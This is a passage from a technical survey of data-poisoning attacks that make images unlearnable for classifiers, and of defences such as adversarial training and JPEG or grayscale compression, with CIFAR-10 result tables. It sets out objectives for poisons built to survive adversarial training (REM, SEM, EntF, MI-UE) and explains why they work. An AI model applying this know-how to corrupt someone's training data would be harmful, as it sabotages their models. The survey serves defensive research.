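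| TUE | 11.25 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 86.07 | 84.10 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| TAP | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| EM | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |

On clean data, each increase of 2/255 in the radius lowers accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points. This fits *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026), which describes a loss of accuracy proportional to the strength of the poison that the trainer tries to match. AT-8 lowers clean accuracy by 9.35 points in total, so the network makes about 2.7 times as many errors as after standard training. Different training settings may account for part of the initial drop to AT-2, because Zhu and colleagues trained the standard network for 200 epochs and the others for 100, with a different learning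 rate.

The smallest radius, AT-2, already removes the effect of AR noise, with accuracy of 92.45% on AR images and 91.95% on clean ones. It also works well against TUE and NTGA. But accuracy is only 22.48% on TAP and 17.66% on GUE, hardly better than with no defence. AR noise depends on precise relations between neighbouring pixel values, which small changes may disrupt. TAP noise contains features that a surrogate associates with other classes, which may be harder to remove.

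None of the six poisons has its highest score at AT-8, the radius that matches the usual budget. Tao and colleagues found the same for four of their poisons with an L2 budget of 0.5. The best radius was about 0.4 for class-wise adversarial and helpful noise and about 0.25 for the sample-wise versions. A radius of about 0.1 undid much of the damage from class-wise random noise. The theorem does not cover a radius smaller than the poison's budget, but these results show that the defence can still work there. A smaller radius may weaken a shortcut enough to make the network use the picture, while leaving the picture easier to learn.

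The trainer usually does not know the best radius in advance, and choosing one that is too small can lower accuracy far more than choosing one that is too large. Using AT-4 when AT-2 would have been enough lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points on clean, AR or TUE data, while using AT-2 on images that contain TAP noise lowers it by almost 66 points. If the images are either clean or contain TAP noise, AT-4 gives better expected accuracy than AT-2 whenever the chance of TAP is more than about 3%.

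AT-6 has the best worst-case score on the six poisons in the table, 85.42%, but its accuracy on MI-UE images was only 45.55%, so it is not a safe choice for unknown data. A trainer with some clean labelled images could use them to compare several radii, but would have to repeat the compute-intensive training for each one.

Poisoners can also use a budget larger than the trainer's radius, which removes the guarantee but does not always make the defence fail. Huang and colleagues kept the adversarial training radius at 8/255 and raised the EM budget to 24/255, which lowered accuracy from about 85% to 79%. Liu and colleagues only doubled the EM budget, to 16/255, but accuracy fell further, from 84.80% to 61.58%. In the same study, doubling the budget hardly changed the results for TAP or SEP.

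Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved that if the poison's budget is more than four times the training radius, a poisoner can make noise that leaves the data linearly separable even during adversarial training. Against AT-8, this means a budget above 32/255, four times the usual limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a poison with a smaller budget may still succeed.

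Increasing the radius to match a much stronger poison may not be practical. Huang and colleagues reported that adversarial training with a radius of 16/255 or 24/255 had trouble converging even on CIFAR-10. The 2026 tests stop at 8/255, but if clean accuracy kept falling by 2.2 to 2.5 points per 2/255, it would be about 75% at 16/255.

Tao and colleagues warn that adversarial training can also widen differences in accuracy between groups, which the average accuracy may hide. A trainer who needs reliable results for every class should therefore check each class's accuracy as well as the overall score.

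FAT somewhat improves the tradeoff. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 9.4 for standard adversarial training, and did better on five of the six poisons. They suggest this may be because FAT aims for a tighter upper bound on the adversarial risk.

A more recent alternative, from Dang and colleagues, replaces pixel-level perturbations with learned combinations of ordinary image changes, such as blurring and shearing, that raise the loss of a surrogate trained on the poisoned images. With a ResNet-18, this gave 80.0% accuracy on EM images and 85.88% on NTGA images. Zhu and colleagues' AT-8 scores were 84.57% and 84.22%, so the newer method did not clearly recover more accuracy, though the training settings may differ.

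### The cost of computation

Most of the extra computation comes from the search for the worst perturbation. Each PGD step requires one forward pass through the network to calculate the loss and one backward pass to find how each pixel affects it. With seven steps and a final parameter update, adversarial training runs this pair of passes eight times per image in each epoch, compared with once in ordinary training. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, that is 40 million pairs of passes instead of 5 million.

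Measured times are close to this estimate. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took seven times as long as image shortcut squeezing (ISS), which compresses the images and then trains normally. They add that the difference matters more with larger datasets and higher image resolutions. Taking seven times as long may be acceptable for a small network that trains in half an hour, but it could make training on millions of large photographs impractical.

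Fast adversarial training reduces computation, typically by replacing the series of PGD steps with a single larger step, so that each image needs about two forward and backward passes instead of eight. However, it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger perturbations while still appearing robust to the single-step ones used in training. The measured loss would then greatly underestimate the adversarial risk, and a low value would be weak evidence of low clean error. Research on this problem continues, for example in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026).

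Zhu, Yu and Gao reduce the computation by using a smaller network to search for perturbations. They first adversarially train a simple two-layer network on the poisoned images. They then use PGD to find perturbations that make the images hard for this network to classify, add them to the images, and train the main network on the result with strong augmentation. They found that simple networks can easily fit existing unlearnable examples, so noise that stops a simple network from fitting them should also stop a larger one from learning the shortcut. They report that the method can outperform adversarial training with less computation. The theorem of Tao and colleagues does not cover this method, because the worst perturbation for the small network need not be the worst for the main network.

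## Poisons that survive adversarial training

The guarantee behind adversarial training holds only if the trainer's radius is at least as large as the poisoner's changes, measured in the same norm. The guarantee is also of little use unless the network reaches low adversarial risk on the poisoned images. Existing poisons exploit each of these conditions. Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) and stable error-minimizing noise (SEM) work when the radius is about half the poison's budget or less. EntF and MI-UE still do damage when the radius equals the budget. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) makes changes that an L-infinity radius does not cover.

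Zhu and colleagues compared four of these poisons on CIFAR-10 in 2026, each with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18.

| Training data | Standard training (%) | AT-2 (%) | AT-4 (%) | AT-6 (%) | AT-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| REM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
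| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

The identical AT-8 scores for REM and SEM may be a coincidence or a copying error. Both poisons had already lost most of their effect at AT-6, so a larger radius almost certainly defeats them.

### Noise that keeps the adversarial loss low

Ordinary error-minimizing noise (EM) works by making the training loss small, which leaves the network little to learn. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found that adversarial training raises the loss again. As they increased the radius, the loss curve on EM images came to match the curve on clean images. They therefore designed REM to minimise the loss that remains after the trainer's worst perturbation:

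minimise over θ: Σᵢ min over δᵢ of max over aᵢ of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε and ‖aᵢ‖ ≤ r.

Here θ denotes the parameters of the poisoner's surrogate model, δᵢ is the poison and aᵢ is the perturbation that the poisoner expects the trainer to add. The poisoner alternates between two steps. In the first, the poisoner keeps the surrogate fixed, searches for the aᵢ that raises the loss most, and adjusts δᵢ to lower that loss. In the second, the poisoner keeps δᵢ fixed and updates the surrogate on images that contain both the poison and a new worst perturbation.

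This can't work if r is as large as ε, because aᵢ could then cancel the poison, as in the proof of Tao and colleagues' guarantee. The worst-case loss could therefore never fall below the loss on the clean image.

The noise must also survive random crops and flips, so Fu and colleagues average the loss over several random transformations of each image. Without this averaging, noise prepared for a radius of 4/255 left accuracy at 89.41% under AT-4, almost the same as on clean data. With averaging, accuracy fell to 48.16%.

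The poisoner also has to guess the radius the trainer will use. Fu and colleagues prepared REM noise for four radii and trained with each, and the table shows the results.

| Trainer's method | Clean data (%) | REM for 1/255 (%) | REM for 2/255 (%) | REM for 3/255 (%) | REM for 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.66 | 13.05 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
| AT-1 | 93.74 | 14.28 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
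| AT-2 | 92.37 | 29.78 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| AT-3 | 90.90 | 73.08 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| AT-4 | 89.51 | 86.34 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

Noise prepared for 1/255 does the most damage under ordinary training but hardly any under AT-4. Noise prepared for 3/255 or 4/255 keeps accuracy below 50% throughout, but does less damage under ordinary training.

REM noise for CIFAR-10 took 22 hours to generate. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested which part of the procedure made the noise effective by training on each version with AT-4. When they kept the worst-case perturbations only in the step that adjusts the noise, accuracy was 88.28%, so the poison had almost no effect. When they kept them only in the step that trains the surrogate, accuracy fell to 37.90%, which made the poison stronger than full REM (46.72%). They suspect that noise built against worst-case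 perturbations becomes too specialised because those perturbations vary little.

Their method, SEM, keeps the adversarially trained surrogate but adjusts the noise under random perturbations of the same size. Accuracy under AT-4 fell to 30.26%, and the noise took six hours to make instead of 22. SEM was also stronger than REM on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. It reduced accuracy under AT-4 from 64.50% on clean data to 20.25% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.62% to 37.82% on the ImageNet classes.

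In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also attribute EM's weakness to its surrogate. A normally trained surrogate relies on non-robust features, faint patterns that a small perturbation can change. EM noise therefore misleads only networks that use these patterns, and adversarially trained networks mostly don't.

They argue that REM's surrogate is not truly robust either. The ablation by Liu, Xu and colleagues fits poorly with that claim, since REM lost almost all its strength without adversarial training of the surrogate. But the ablation does support the broader conclusion that the surrogate matters more than how the poisoner adjusts the noise.

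In Fang and colleagues' own method, the poisoner first chooses δᵢ to minimise the plain loss on the surrogate, with no allowance for the trainer's perturbation. The poisoner then trains the surrogate adversarially on the poisoned images, with an extra term for each clean image:

(1/K) Σₖ ( f(xᵢ)ₖ − 1/K )².

K is the number of classes and f(xᵢ)ₖ is the probability the surrogate assigns to class k. The term is zero when the surrogate gives every class the same probability, so it discourages the surrogate from learning anything about the clean pictures. This poison reduced accuracy to 23.12% under AT-4 and 12.71% under standard training. Fang and colleagues did not test beyond AT-4, which is half the poison's budget, so their results don't show whether it would survive AT-8.

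A trainer can defend against REM and SEM by using a larger radius. In the 2026 tests, moving from AT-4 to AT-6 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points but raised accuracy by 42 points on REM images and 57 points on SEM images.

Changing the network architecture can also help. Fu and colleagues used AT-4 to train a DenseNet-121 on REM images made with a ResNet-18 surrogate, and it reached 81.48% accuracy, compared with 83.27% when trained on clean data. However, its clean accuracy was about 6 points below the ResNet-18's. The poisoner can also respond by changing the surrogate. When Fang and colleagues made REM noise with a DenseNet-121 surrogate, DenseNet-121's accuracy fell to 60.51%.

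### How much larger the budget must be

Zhu, Yu and Gao attach a condition to their theorem that a budget of four times the trainer's radius is enough to keep poisoned data linearly separable during adversarial training. For N images with d pixel values each, C classes and radius r on a scale from 0 to 1, it requires

e^(−dr²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC).

This holds on CIFAR-10 only for radii above about 48/255, far larger than anyone uses, but it holds from about 7.7/255 on a 100-class ImageNet subset with 130,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels. The resulting figure of 32/255 against AT-8 therefore applies to large photographs, but the theorem does not establish it for CIFAR-10.

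A second theorem is more useful for small images. If a budget of ε can make the clean dataset linearly separable, a budget of ε + r can keep it separable against a trainer with radius r. With two classes, the poisoner uses ε to separate them, then moves every pixel value by a further r in the direction that favours the correct class. The trainer's worst perturbation can at most cancel this second shift.

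The difference between the budget and the radius therefore matters more than their ratio. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a linear classifier could fit 46.53% of CIFAR-10 training images with no poison, 76.63% after EM poisoning with a budget of 1/255, 93.15% at 2/255 and 99.87% at 4/255. A poison with a budget of 8/255 exceeds the radius of AT-4 by 4/255, enough for almost complete separation, but exceeds that of AT-6 by only 2/255. This fits the sharp recovery from REM and SEM between those two radii.

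The researchers use the same reasoning to explain an earlier poison called ADVIN. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) gave it a budget of 16/255, which is 8/255 larger than the radius used in AT-8. ADVIN computes its noise on an adversarially trained model, but Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training failed only when the noise also pushed all images of a class towards the same wrong class.

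Meeting these criteria guarantees that a strong poison exists, but failing to meet them does not make a trainer safe. A linear classifier can fit only 78.49% of REM-poisoned images even without adversarial training, yet REM works against AT-4. Zhu, Yu and Gao also attributed AT-6's defence against poisons at 8/255 to the small gap of 2/255, but MI-UE has since limited AT-6 to 45.55% accuracy with the same gap.

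### Entangling the classes

Tao and colleagues' bound on the clean error still allows a poison to do considerable harm when the radius equals the budget. Even when trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, a ResNet-18 using AT-8 commonly misclassifies about half of test images under the worst perturbation. A poisoner who makes the classes harder to tell apart can raise the clean error without violating the bound.

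Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, built EntF on this idea. The name stands for entangled features. Their method begins with an adversarially trained reference model and computes the average feature vector, or centroid, of each class. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two ways of choosing the perturbation from there. With g(x) for the features of an image and μ for a centroid, they amount to:

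- **Push:** maximise the distance between g(x + δ) and μ_y, the centroid of the image's own class.
- **Pull:** minimise the distance between g(x + δ) and the centroid of the nearest other class.

A cat image may thus keep its label while its features move towards those of dogs. TAP also gives images the features of another class, but it uses an ordinary surrogate, so adversarial training teaches a network to ignore most of its noise. EntF instead changes the robust features that an adversarially trained network has to rely on. The perturbations added during adversarial training then push the classes still closer together.

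In the 2026 comparison, EntF reduced accuracy under AT-8 to 75.72%, which is 9.4 points lower than with clean training data. Zhu and colleagues write that EntF is ineffective against smaller radii, but their figures show a loss of 10 to 12 points at AT-2, AT-4 and AT-6. With standard training, the loss was only 2.5 points.

Other studies measured different effects. Fang and colleagues found no harm, with 89.52% accuracy under AT-4 compared with 89.51% on clean data. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured 73.61% with adversarial training and 83.10% with no defence. Standard training lost more accuracy there than in the 2026 comparison. The two studies share two researchers, so they are not fully independent. Differences in the reference model or noise strength could explain the gap, but nobody has tested this.

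A trainer who knew that the poison was EntF could use standard training, which would restore accuracy to 91.96% on the 2026 figures and save most of the computation. Standard training would fail badly against almost any other poison. Zhu, Yu and Gao reached 90.84% on EntF images with stronger augmentation, which combines random resized crops, flips, colour changes and grayscale, but the same augmentation gave only 57 to 79% on the other seven poisons in their test. Wen and colleagues also report that a hybrid attack can harm standard and adversarial training at once, in which case switching to standard training would not solve the problem.

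### Packing each class together

MI-UE damages both kinds of training with a single objective. It makes the network's features for images of the same class as alike as possible and keeps those of different classes apart. Let zⱼ be the features of poisoned image j in a batch. The main part of the loss that the poisoner minimises is

log( 1 + Dⱼ/Sⱼ ), where Dⱼ = Σ exp(zⱼ·zₖ/τ) over images k of other classes, and Sⱼ is the same sum over images of the same class.

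The temperature τ, set to 0.1, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. In a batch with nine images from other classes for every one from the same class, the loss is log 10, about 2.3, when all similarities are equal. It falls to about 0.003 when images of the same class have a similarity of 0.9 and all others 0.1.

A second term, with a weight of 0.1, directly penalises distances between features. It contributes little, since accuracy under standard training was 10.09% without it and 9.95% with it. Without the similarity term, accuracy rose to 51.65%.

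The poisoner alternates between training a surrogate on the poisoned images and taking ten small steps that lower this loss, clipping the noise to 8/255 each time. Although the surrogate is trained in the ordinary way, MI-UE holds AT-4 to 31.79% accuracy, close to SEM's 29.77%, which counts against Fang and colleagues' view that a robust surrogate is essential. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 3.6 hours, about one and a half times as long as EM took.

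With AT-8, MI-UE reduced accuracy to 70.56%, compared with 75.72% for EntF and at least 82.70% for the older poisons in the study. MI-UE's clean error was therefore about 29%, and by Tao and colleagues' theorem the adversarial error on new poisoned images was at least as high. The theorem still held, but the trainer could not make the adversarial risk small enough for the theorem's bound to help. MI-UE's designers reported these results and had a reason to choose favourable settings, so independent tests would make the results more convincing.

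Raising the radius from 6/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy on MI-UE images by 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. A still larger radius might recover more, but would probably lower clean accuracy further.

Other defences do better against MI-UE. Zhu and colleagues tested AVA, which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to clean the images before training. Accuracy was 86.18% with MI-UE images and 89.15% with clean ones, both higher than with AT-8. D-VAE, which also purifies the images, gave 84.86% with MI-UE images and 93.29% with clean ones. Even simple compression reached 81.35% with MI-UE images. MI-UE therefore works well against adversarial training, but much less well against defences that change the images before training.

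### Changes that the radius does not cover

The guarantee does not cover OPS, which changes one pixel by far more than the radius. In tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson, adversarial training made this poison more harmful, lowering accuracy from 36.55% with standard training to 14.41%. The defence suppresses faint but useful details across the picture and leaves the altered pixel nearly intact, which may make the model rely more on that pixel.

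This result also contradicts the general claim by Fang and colleagues that poisons made without a surrogate, including OPS, are susceptible to adversarial training because their noise is unrelated to the image's features. The claim fits autoregressive noise, which AT-2 removes completely, but not a change that exceeds the radius.

The trainer could switch to the L2 norm. Changing a pixel from black to white has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73, when channel values run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by more than 12 points, so a radius large enough to cover OPS would probably produce a poor classifier. CutMix is a much better defence, because it recovers much of the accuracy on OPS images without lowering clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

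CUDA, a poison based on convolution, departs from the usual budget in a different way. The poisoner chooses a small filter for each class and applies it to every image of that class, so the kind of blur predicts the label. Pixels change most at edges. For example, if four neighbouring pixels have the values 50, 50, 200 and 200, averaging each value with its two neighbours turns the second 50 into 100, a change of 50 steps, which is more than six times the radius of AT-8.

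Adversarial training may still weaken such a poison, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and a radius of 50/255 would be impractical. Such a poison also degrades image quality. CUDA hardly works when its changes are limited to 8/255, so most of its strength seems to come from changes that a careful viewer could notice.

### Poisons aimed at robustness

Some people use adversarial training for its original purpose, which is to protect the finished model from altered test images. They measure robust accuracy, the model's accuracy on images an attacker has altered. A poison can ruin robust accuracy even if ordinary accuracy looks normal. With the ADVIN poison, robust accuracy was above 90% on the training images but below 1% on test images.

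*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) studies stability attacks, which are poisons designed to survive adversarial training. The poisoner strengthens non-robust features in the training images so that the network learns to depend on them despite adversarial training. An attacker can then reverse those features at test time.

In Tao and colleagues' two-class model, when the poisoner exaggerates the weak features, adversarial training only returns them to their natural weight, so the network still depends on them. The table also includes a test-time attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, as much as the poisoner can.

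| Training data | Trainer's radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2η | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Weak features exaggerated | 2η | 92.1 | 49.4 |
| Weak features exaggerated | 4η | 84.1 | 83.6 |

The poison raises ordinary accuracy by 8 points but reduces robust accuracy to the level of random guessing, so someone who checks only ordinary accuracy would think the data had improved.

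Doubling the radius solves the problem in this model, for a reason that applies generally. The poisoner has moved each training image by at most ε, and the test-time attacker can move the clean image by another ε, so every attacked image lies within 2ε of the poisoned one. For the usual budget this means AT-16, which would probably reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only about 75%. A trainer who needs only clean accuracy has no reason to accept that loss.

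## The case for compression: image shortcut squeezing

Liu and colleagues claimed in 2023 that compressing the training images and then training normally restores about as much accuracy as adversarial training, in about a seventh of the time. In their method, image shortcut squeezing (ISS), the trainer simply converts the images to grayscale, saves them as low-quality JPEGs, or reduces their bit depth, which means keeping fewer colour levels. At the time, most researchers believed that no practical and effective countermeasure to unlearnable examples existed.

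On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression gave an average accuracy of 81.73% across eleven of the twelve poisons tested. The average leaves out TensorClog, which did little damage in the first place. But JPEG also lowered accuracy on clean images by 9.3 points, almost as much as adversarial training did.

### Smooth noise and fine-grained noise

The best operation depends on the noise's spatial frequency, which is how quickly its values change from one pixel to the next. A broad patch of slightly redder pixels has a low frequency, and a chessboard of slightly lighter and darker pixels has a high one.

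Liu and colleagues found that a poison's frequency depends on how long the poisoner trains the surrogate. Error-minimizing noise (EM), its robust variant REM, NTGA, Deep Confuse and ShortcutGen all use a surrogate from early in training. Their noise is smooth but differs strongly between the red, green and blue channels. Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), SEP, HYPO and TensorClog use a fully trained surrogate, and their noise is fine-grained.

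The proposed explanation is the frequency principle, the observation that neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns before fine ones. Noise computed on a barely trained surrogate therefore exploits smooth patterns. To test this, the paper computed noise on a surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 epochs, once to minimise the surrogate's error and once to maximise it. Both kinds of noise looked finer at later epochs. This evidence is visual, but the defence results also support the explanation. EM and HYPO both minimise the surrogate's error and differ mainly in how well trained the surrogate is. Grayscale raised accuracy on EM images from 21.05% to 93.01%, but lowered it on HYPO images from 71.54% to 61.86%.

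The three poisons made without a surrogate model also vary in frequency. Linearly separable perturbations (LSP) consist of uniform blocks and are mostly smooth, while autoregressive noise (AR) has a fine texture. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) is an extreme case of high-frequency noise.

Networks seem to learn smooth noise more readily when both kinds are present. The researchers added EM and TAP noise to the same images, trained a network on them, and tested it on each kind of noise separately. The network soon reached high accuracy on the smooth EM noise but not on the TAP noise. In another test, they averaged the two perturbations, which kept the total within the usual budget. Accuracy was 36.07% with no defence, 18.93% with grayscale and 84.62% with JPEG. Grayscale probably removed the EM noise, so the network learned the TAP noise instead.

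### What grayscale removes

Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one weighted sum, which the trainer copies back to all three channels:

g = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

Suppose a poisoner raises the red value by 8 and lowers the green value by 4. The sum changes by 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4, or about 0.04, so the perturbation disappears. If the poisoner raises all three values by 8, the sum also rises by 8 and the perturbation survives.

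The exact weights matter little for EM. A plain average of the three channels gave 91.83% accuracy, compared with 93.01% for the standard weights. Copying one channel to the other two still gave between 86.60% and 87.91%, although it leaves that channel's noise intact. This suggests much of the EM shortcut lies in the differences between channels.

### One perturbation through JPEG

JPEG compression has four main steps:

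1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels. It often halves the resolution of the colour channels.
2. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value.
3. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine.
4. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This is called quantisation.

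For a block with values f(x, y), the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other frequency. With a step size q, the decoder recovers only q × round(F/q). Any strength smaller than half a step becomes zero.

The step sizes come from a standard table, with larger steps for most fine patterns because people notice those patterns less. For quality settings below 50, common software multiplies the table's values by 50 divided by the quality setting. The steps are therefore five times the table's values at quality 10, up to a limit of 255, and about 1.7 times at quality 30.

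In a plain grey block where every value is 128, all 64 strengths are zero. If a poisoner adds a chessboard of +8 and −8, the strongest resulting pattern is the finest one, with a strength of 52.6. At quality 10 its step is 255, and 52.6/255 is 0.21, which rounds to zero. The other strengths also round to zero, so the decoder returns a plain grey block.

If the poisoner instead adds 8 to every value, the flat pattern has a strength of 64 and a step of 80. The ratio of 0.8 rounds up to 1, so the decoder returns a block of 138, and the perturbation grows from 8 to 10. The table also includes the colour shift from the grayscale example, which changes one colour-difference channel by about 5.7.

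| Noise added to the grey block | Largest strength | Step, quality 10 | Change after quality 10 | Step, quality 30 | Change after quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard of +8 and −8 | 52.6 | 255 | none | 164 | none |
| +8 everywhere | 64 | 80 | +10 | 27 | +6.8 |
| Red +8, green −4 (colour channel +5.7) | 45.4 | 85 | +10.6 | 28 | +7 |

JPEG therefore removes fine noise easily, but smooth noise can survive it. A real photograph's own content also contributes to each strength, so at quality 10 the same colour shift changes the rounded value in only about half of the blocks, which makes it an unreliable clue to the label. At quality 30, the shift changes the rounded value by at least one step in every block.

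An experiment by Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, supports the view that JPEG protects against EM mainly by rounding. They trained a ResNet-18 on images after removing all frequencies above half the maximum. On EM images, this low-pass filter alone raised accuracy only from 16.42% to 23.56%. When they combined the filter with JPEG, accuracy was 25.48% at quality 90 and 81.93% at quality 10. Since the filter was the same at both qualities, the gain came from the coarser rounding.

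Cai and colleagues instead conclude from their tests that existing poisons rely mainly on high frequencies. This conclusion fits poorly with their EM result but better with LSP, where the filter alone raised accuracy from 13.54% to 54.16%. LSP's blocks are smooth inside but have sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, so the division into smooth and fine-grained poisons is only approximate.

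### Why reducing the bit depth works less well

Liu and colleagues reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 2, which leaves four levels instead of 256. If the levels are 0, 64, 128 and 192, and each value rounds down to the nearest level, then 100 and 108 both become 64, so a perturbation of 8 disappears.

However, 124 becomes 64 while 132 becomes 128, so here the same perturbation grows from 8 to 64. If all 256 values were equally common, this would happen to 24 of them, so the average change would still be 6 steps (24 × 64/256). A network that combines information from many pixels could still detect the noise. JPEG avoids this problem for fine noise because the finest patterns in most photographs have strengths close to zero, so a small addition rarely pushes them past the rounding threshold.

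Keeping more levels weakens the defence further. With 3 bits instead of 2, accuracy fell from 36.46% to 24.99% on EM images and from 45.99% to 18.29% on TAP images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the 2023 results for a ResNet-18, with JPEG at quality 10 and a bit depth of 2. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 for the first nine poisons, an L2 norm of 1 for LSP and AR, and one pixel for OPS.

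| Poison | Surrogate | No defence (%) | Bit depth (%) | Grayscale (%) | JPEG (%) | Grayscale and JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 94.68 | 88.65 | 92.41 | 85.38 | 83.79 |
| Deep Confuse | slightly trained | 16.30 | 61.10 | 93.07 | 81.84 | 83.09 |
| NTGA | slightly trained | 42.46 | 62.50 | 74.32 | 69.49 | 69.86 |
| EM | slightly trained | 21.05 | 36.46 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 |
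| REM | slightly trained | 25.44 | 40.77 | 92.84 | 82.28 | 83.00 |
| ShortcutGen | slightly trained | 33.05 | 70.14 | 86.42 | 79.49 | 79.21 |
| TensorClog | fully trained | 88.70 | 84.85 | 79.75 | 85.29 | 82.43 |
| HYPO | fully trained | 71.54 | 83.50 | 61.86 | 85.45 | 82.94 |
| TAP | fully trained | 8.17 | 45.99 | 9.11 | 83.87 | 81.94 |
| SEP | fully trained | 3.85 | 47.43 | 3.57 | 84.37 | 82.18 |
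| LSP | none | 19.07 | 66.19 | 82.47 | 83.01 | 79.05 |
| AR | none | 13.28 | 31.54 | 34.04 | 85.15 | 82.81 |
| OPS | none | 36.55 | 53.76 | 42.44 | 82.53 | 79.10 |

Grayscale is the best operation against all five poisons made with a slightly trained surrogate. It brings accuracy on EM, REM and Deep Confuse within two points of ordinary training on clean data. Grayscale is not useful against TAP or SEP, where JPEG gives about 84% accuracy.

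Liu and colleagues report that ISS beats the best earlier preprocessing method, a median filter, by 37.97 points. The filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. It averaged about 44% on the same eleven poisons but was the best method against OPS, at 85.16%, because a single odd pixel rarely supplies the middle value. Liu and colleagues also tested a Gaussian blur, but its standard deviation was only 0.1 pixels, which leaves an image practically unchanged, so its poor results do not show whether blurring works.

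The paper also states that ISS slightly outperforms adversarial training. Over the eleven poisons, JPEG averages 81.7% and adversarial training averages 75.2%. Nearly all of this gap comes from OPS, which an L-infinity radius does not cover. Without OPS, the averages are 81.6% and 81.2%.

JPEG compression also worked on four other convolutional networks, giving 75% to 86% accuracy on every poison except NTGA, where it gave 67% to 74%. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached only 53% to 63% with JPEG. The poison may not be the main cause of this low accuracy, since the transformer scored 67.49% on HYPO images without a defence and 55.17% with JPEG.

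Some of the grayscale results in the table are less certain than they look. The 92.84% for REM looks too high, because the same study measured only 66% to 78% with the four other convolutional networks. Liu, Chen and Zhang measured 69.35% for REM with a ResNet-18 in 2026. Their EM results agree with the earlier ones, at 89.15% on poisoned images and 88.84% on clean ones. For AR with grayscale, the 2023 paper lists 34.04% in one table and 69.37% in another.

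### The price on clean images

Grayscale lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points in the 2023 study and by 2.6 points in Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests. The drop is small because colour contributes little to recognising most objects.

The other operations lower accuracy more, by 6.0 points with 2-bit colour, 9.3 with JPEG at quality 10, and 10.9 with grayscale and JPEG together. Liu and colleagues list a small loss of clean accuracy among the advantages of ISS over adversarial training, but this holds only for grayscale. JPEG left clean accuracy at 85.38%, compared with 84.99% for adversarial training. Another table in their paper gives 88.65% for JPEG on clean data, which matches the bit-depth score and is probably a misprint.

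*Image Shortcut Squeezing* suggests combining grayscale and JPEG when the trainer doesn't know which poison is present. In its own experiments, however, JPEG alone did better on average, with 81.7% accuracy over the eleven poisons compared with 80.6% for the combination. Adding grayscale raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on Deep Confuse, NTGA, EM and REM, and lowered it on the other eight poisons and on clean images.

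### Whether compression removed the poison

To check that ISS works by suppressing the noise, the researchers trained a network on each poison and tested it on images with the same poison. Accuracy was between 93.79% and 100%, which confirms that the networks had learned to use the noise. When they compressed the poisoned test images first, accuracy fell to between 10.06% and 25.39%, so they concluded that ISS had suppressed the noise.

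The test probably exaggerates the effect. A network trained on TensorClog images classified 87.86% of clean test images correctly, so it had mostly learned from the pictures rather than the noise. If compression had removed only the noise, the network's accuracy should have stayed near 88%, but it fell to 24.16%. These networks were trained without any compressed images, so the compression itself must have lowered their accuracy.

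The training results are better evidence. For ten of the twelve poisons, a network trained on JPEG-compressed poisoned images comes within 4 points of one trained on compressed clean images. The exceptions are ShortcutGen, with a gap of 5.9 points, and NTGA, with a gap of 15.9.

### Compressing the test images as well

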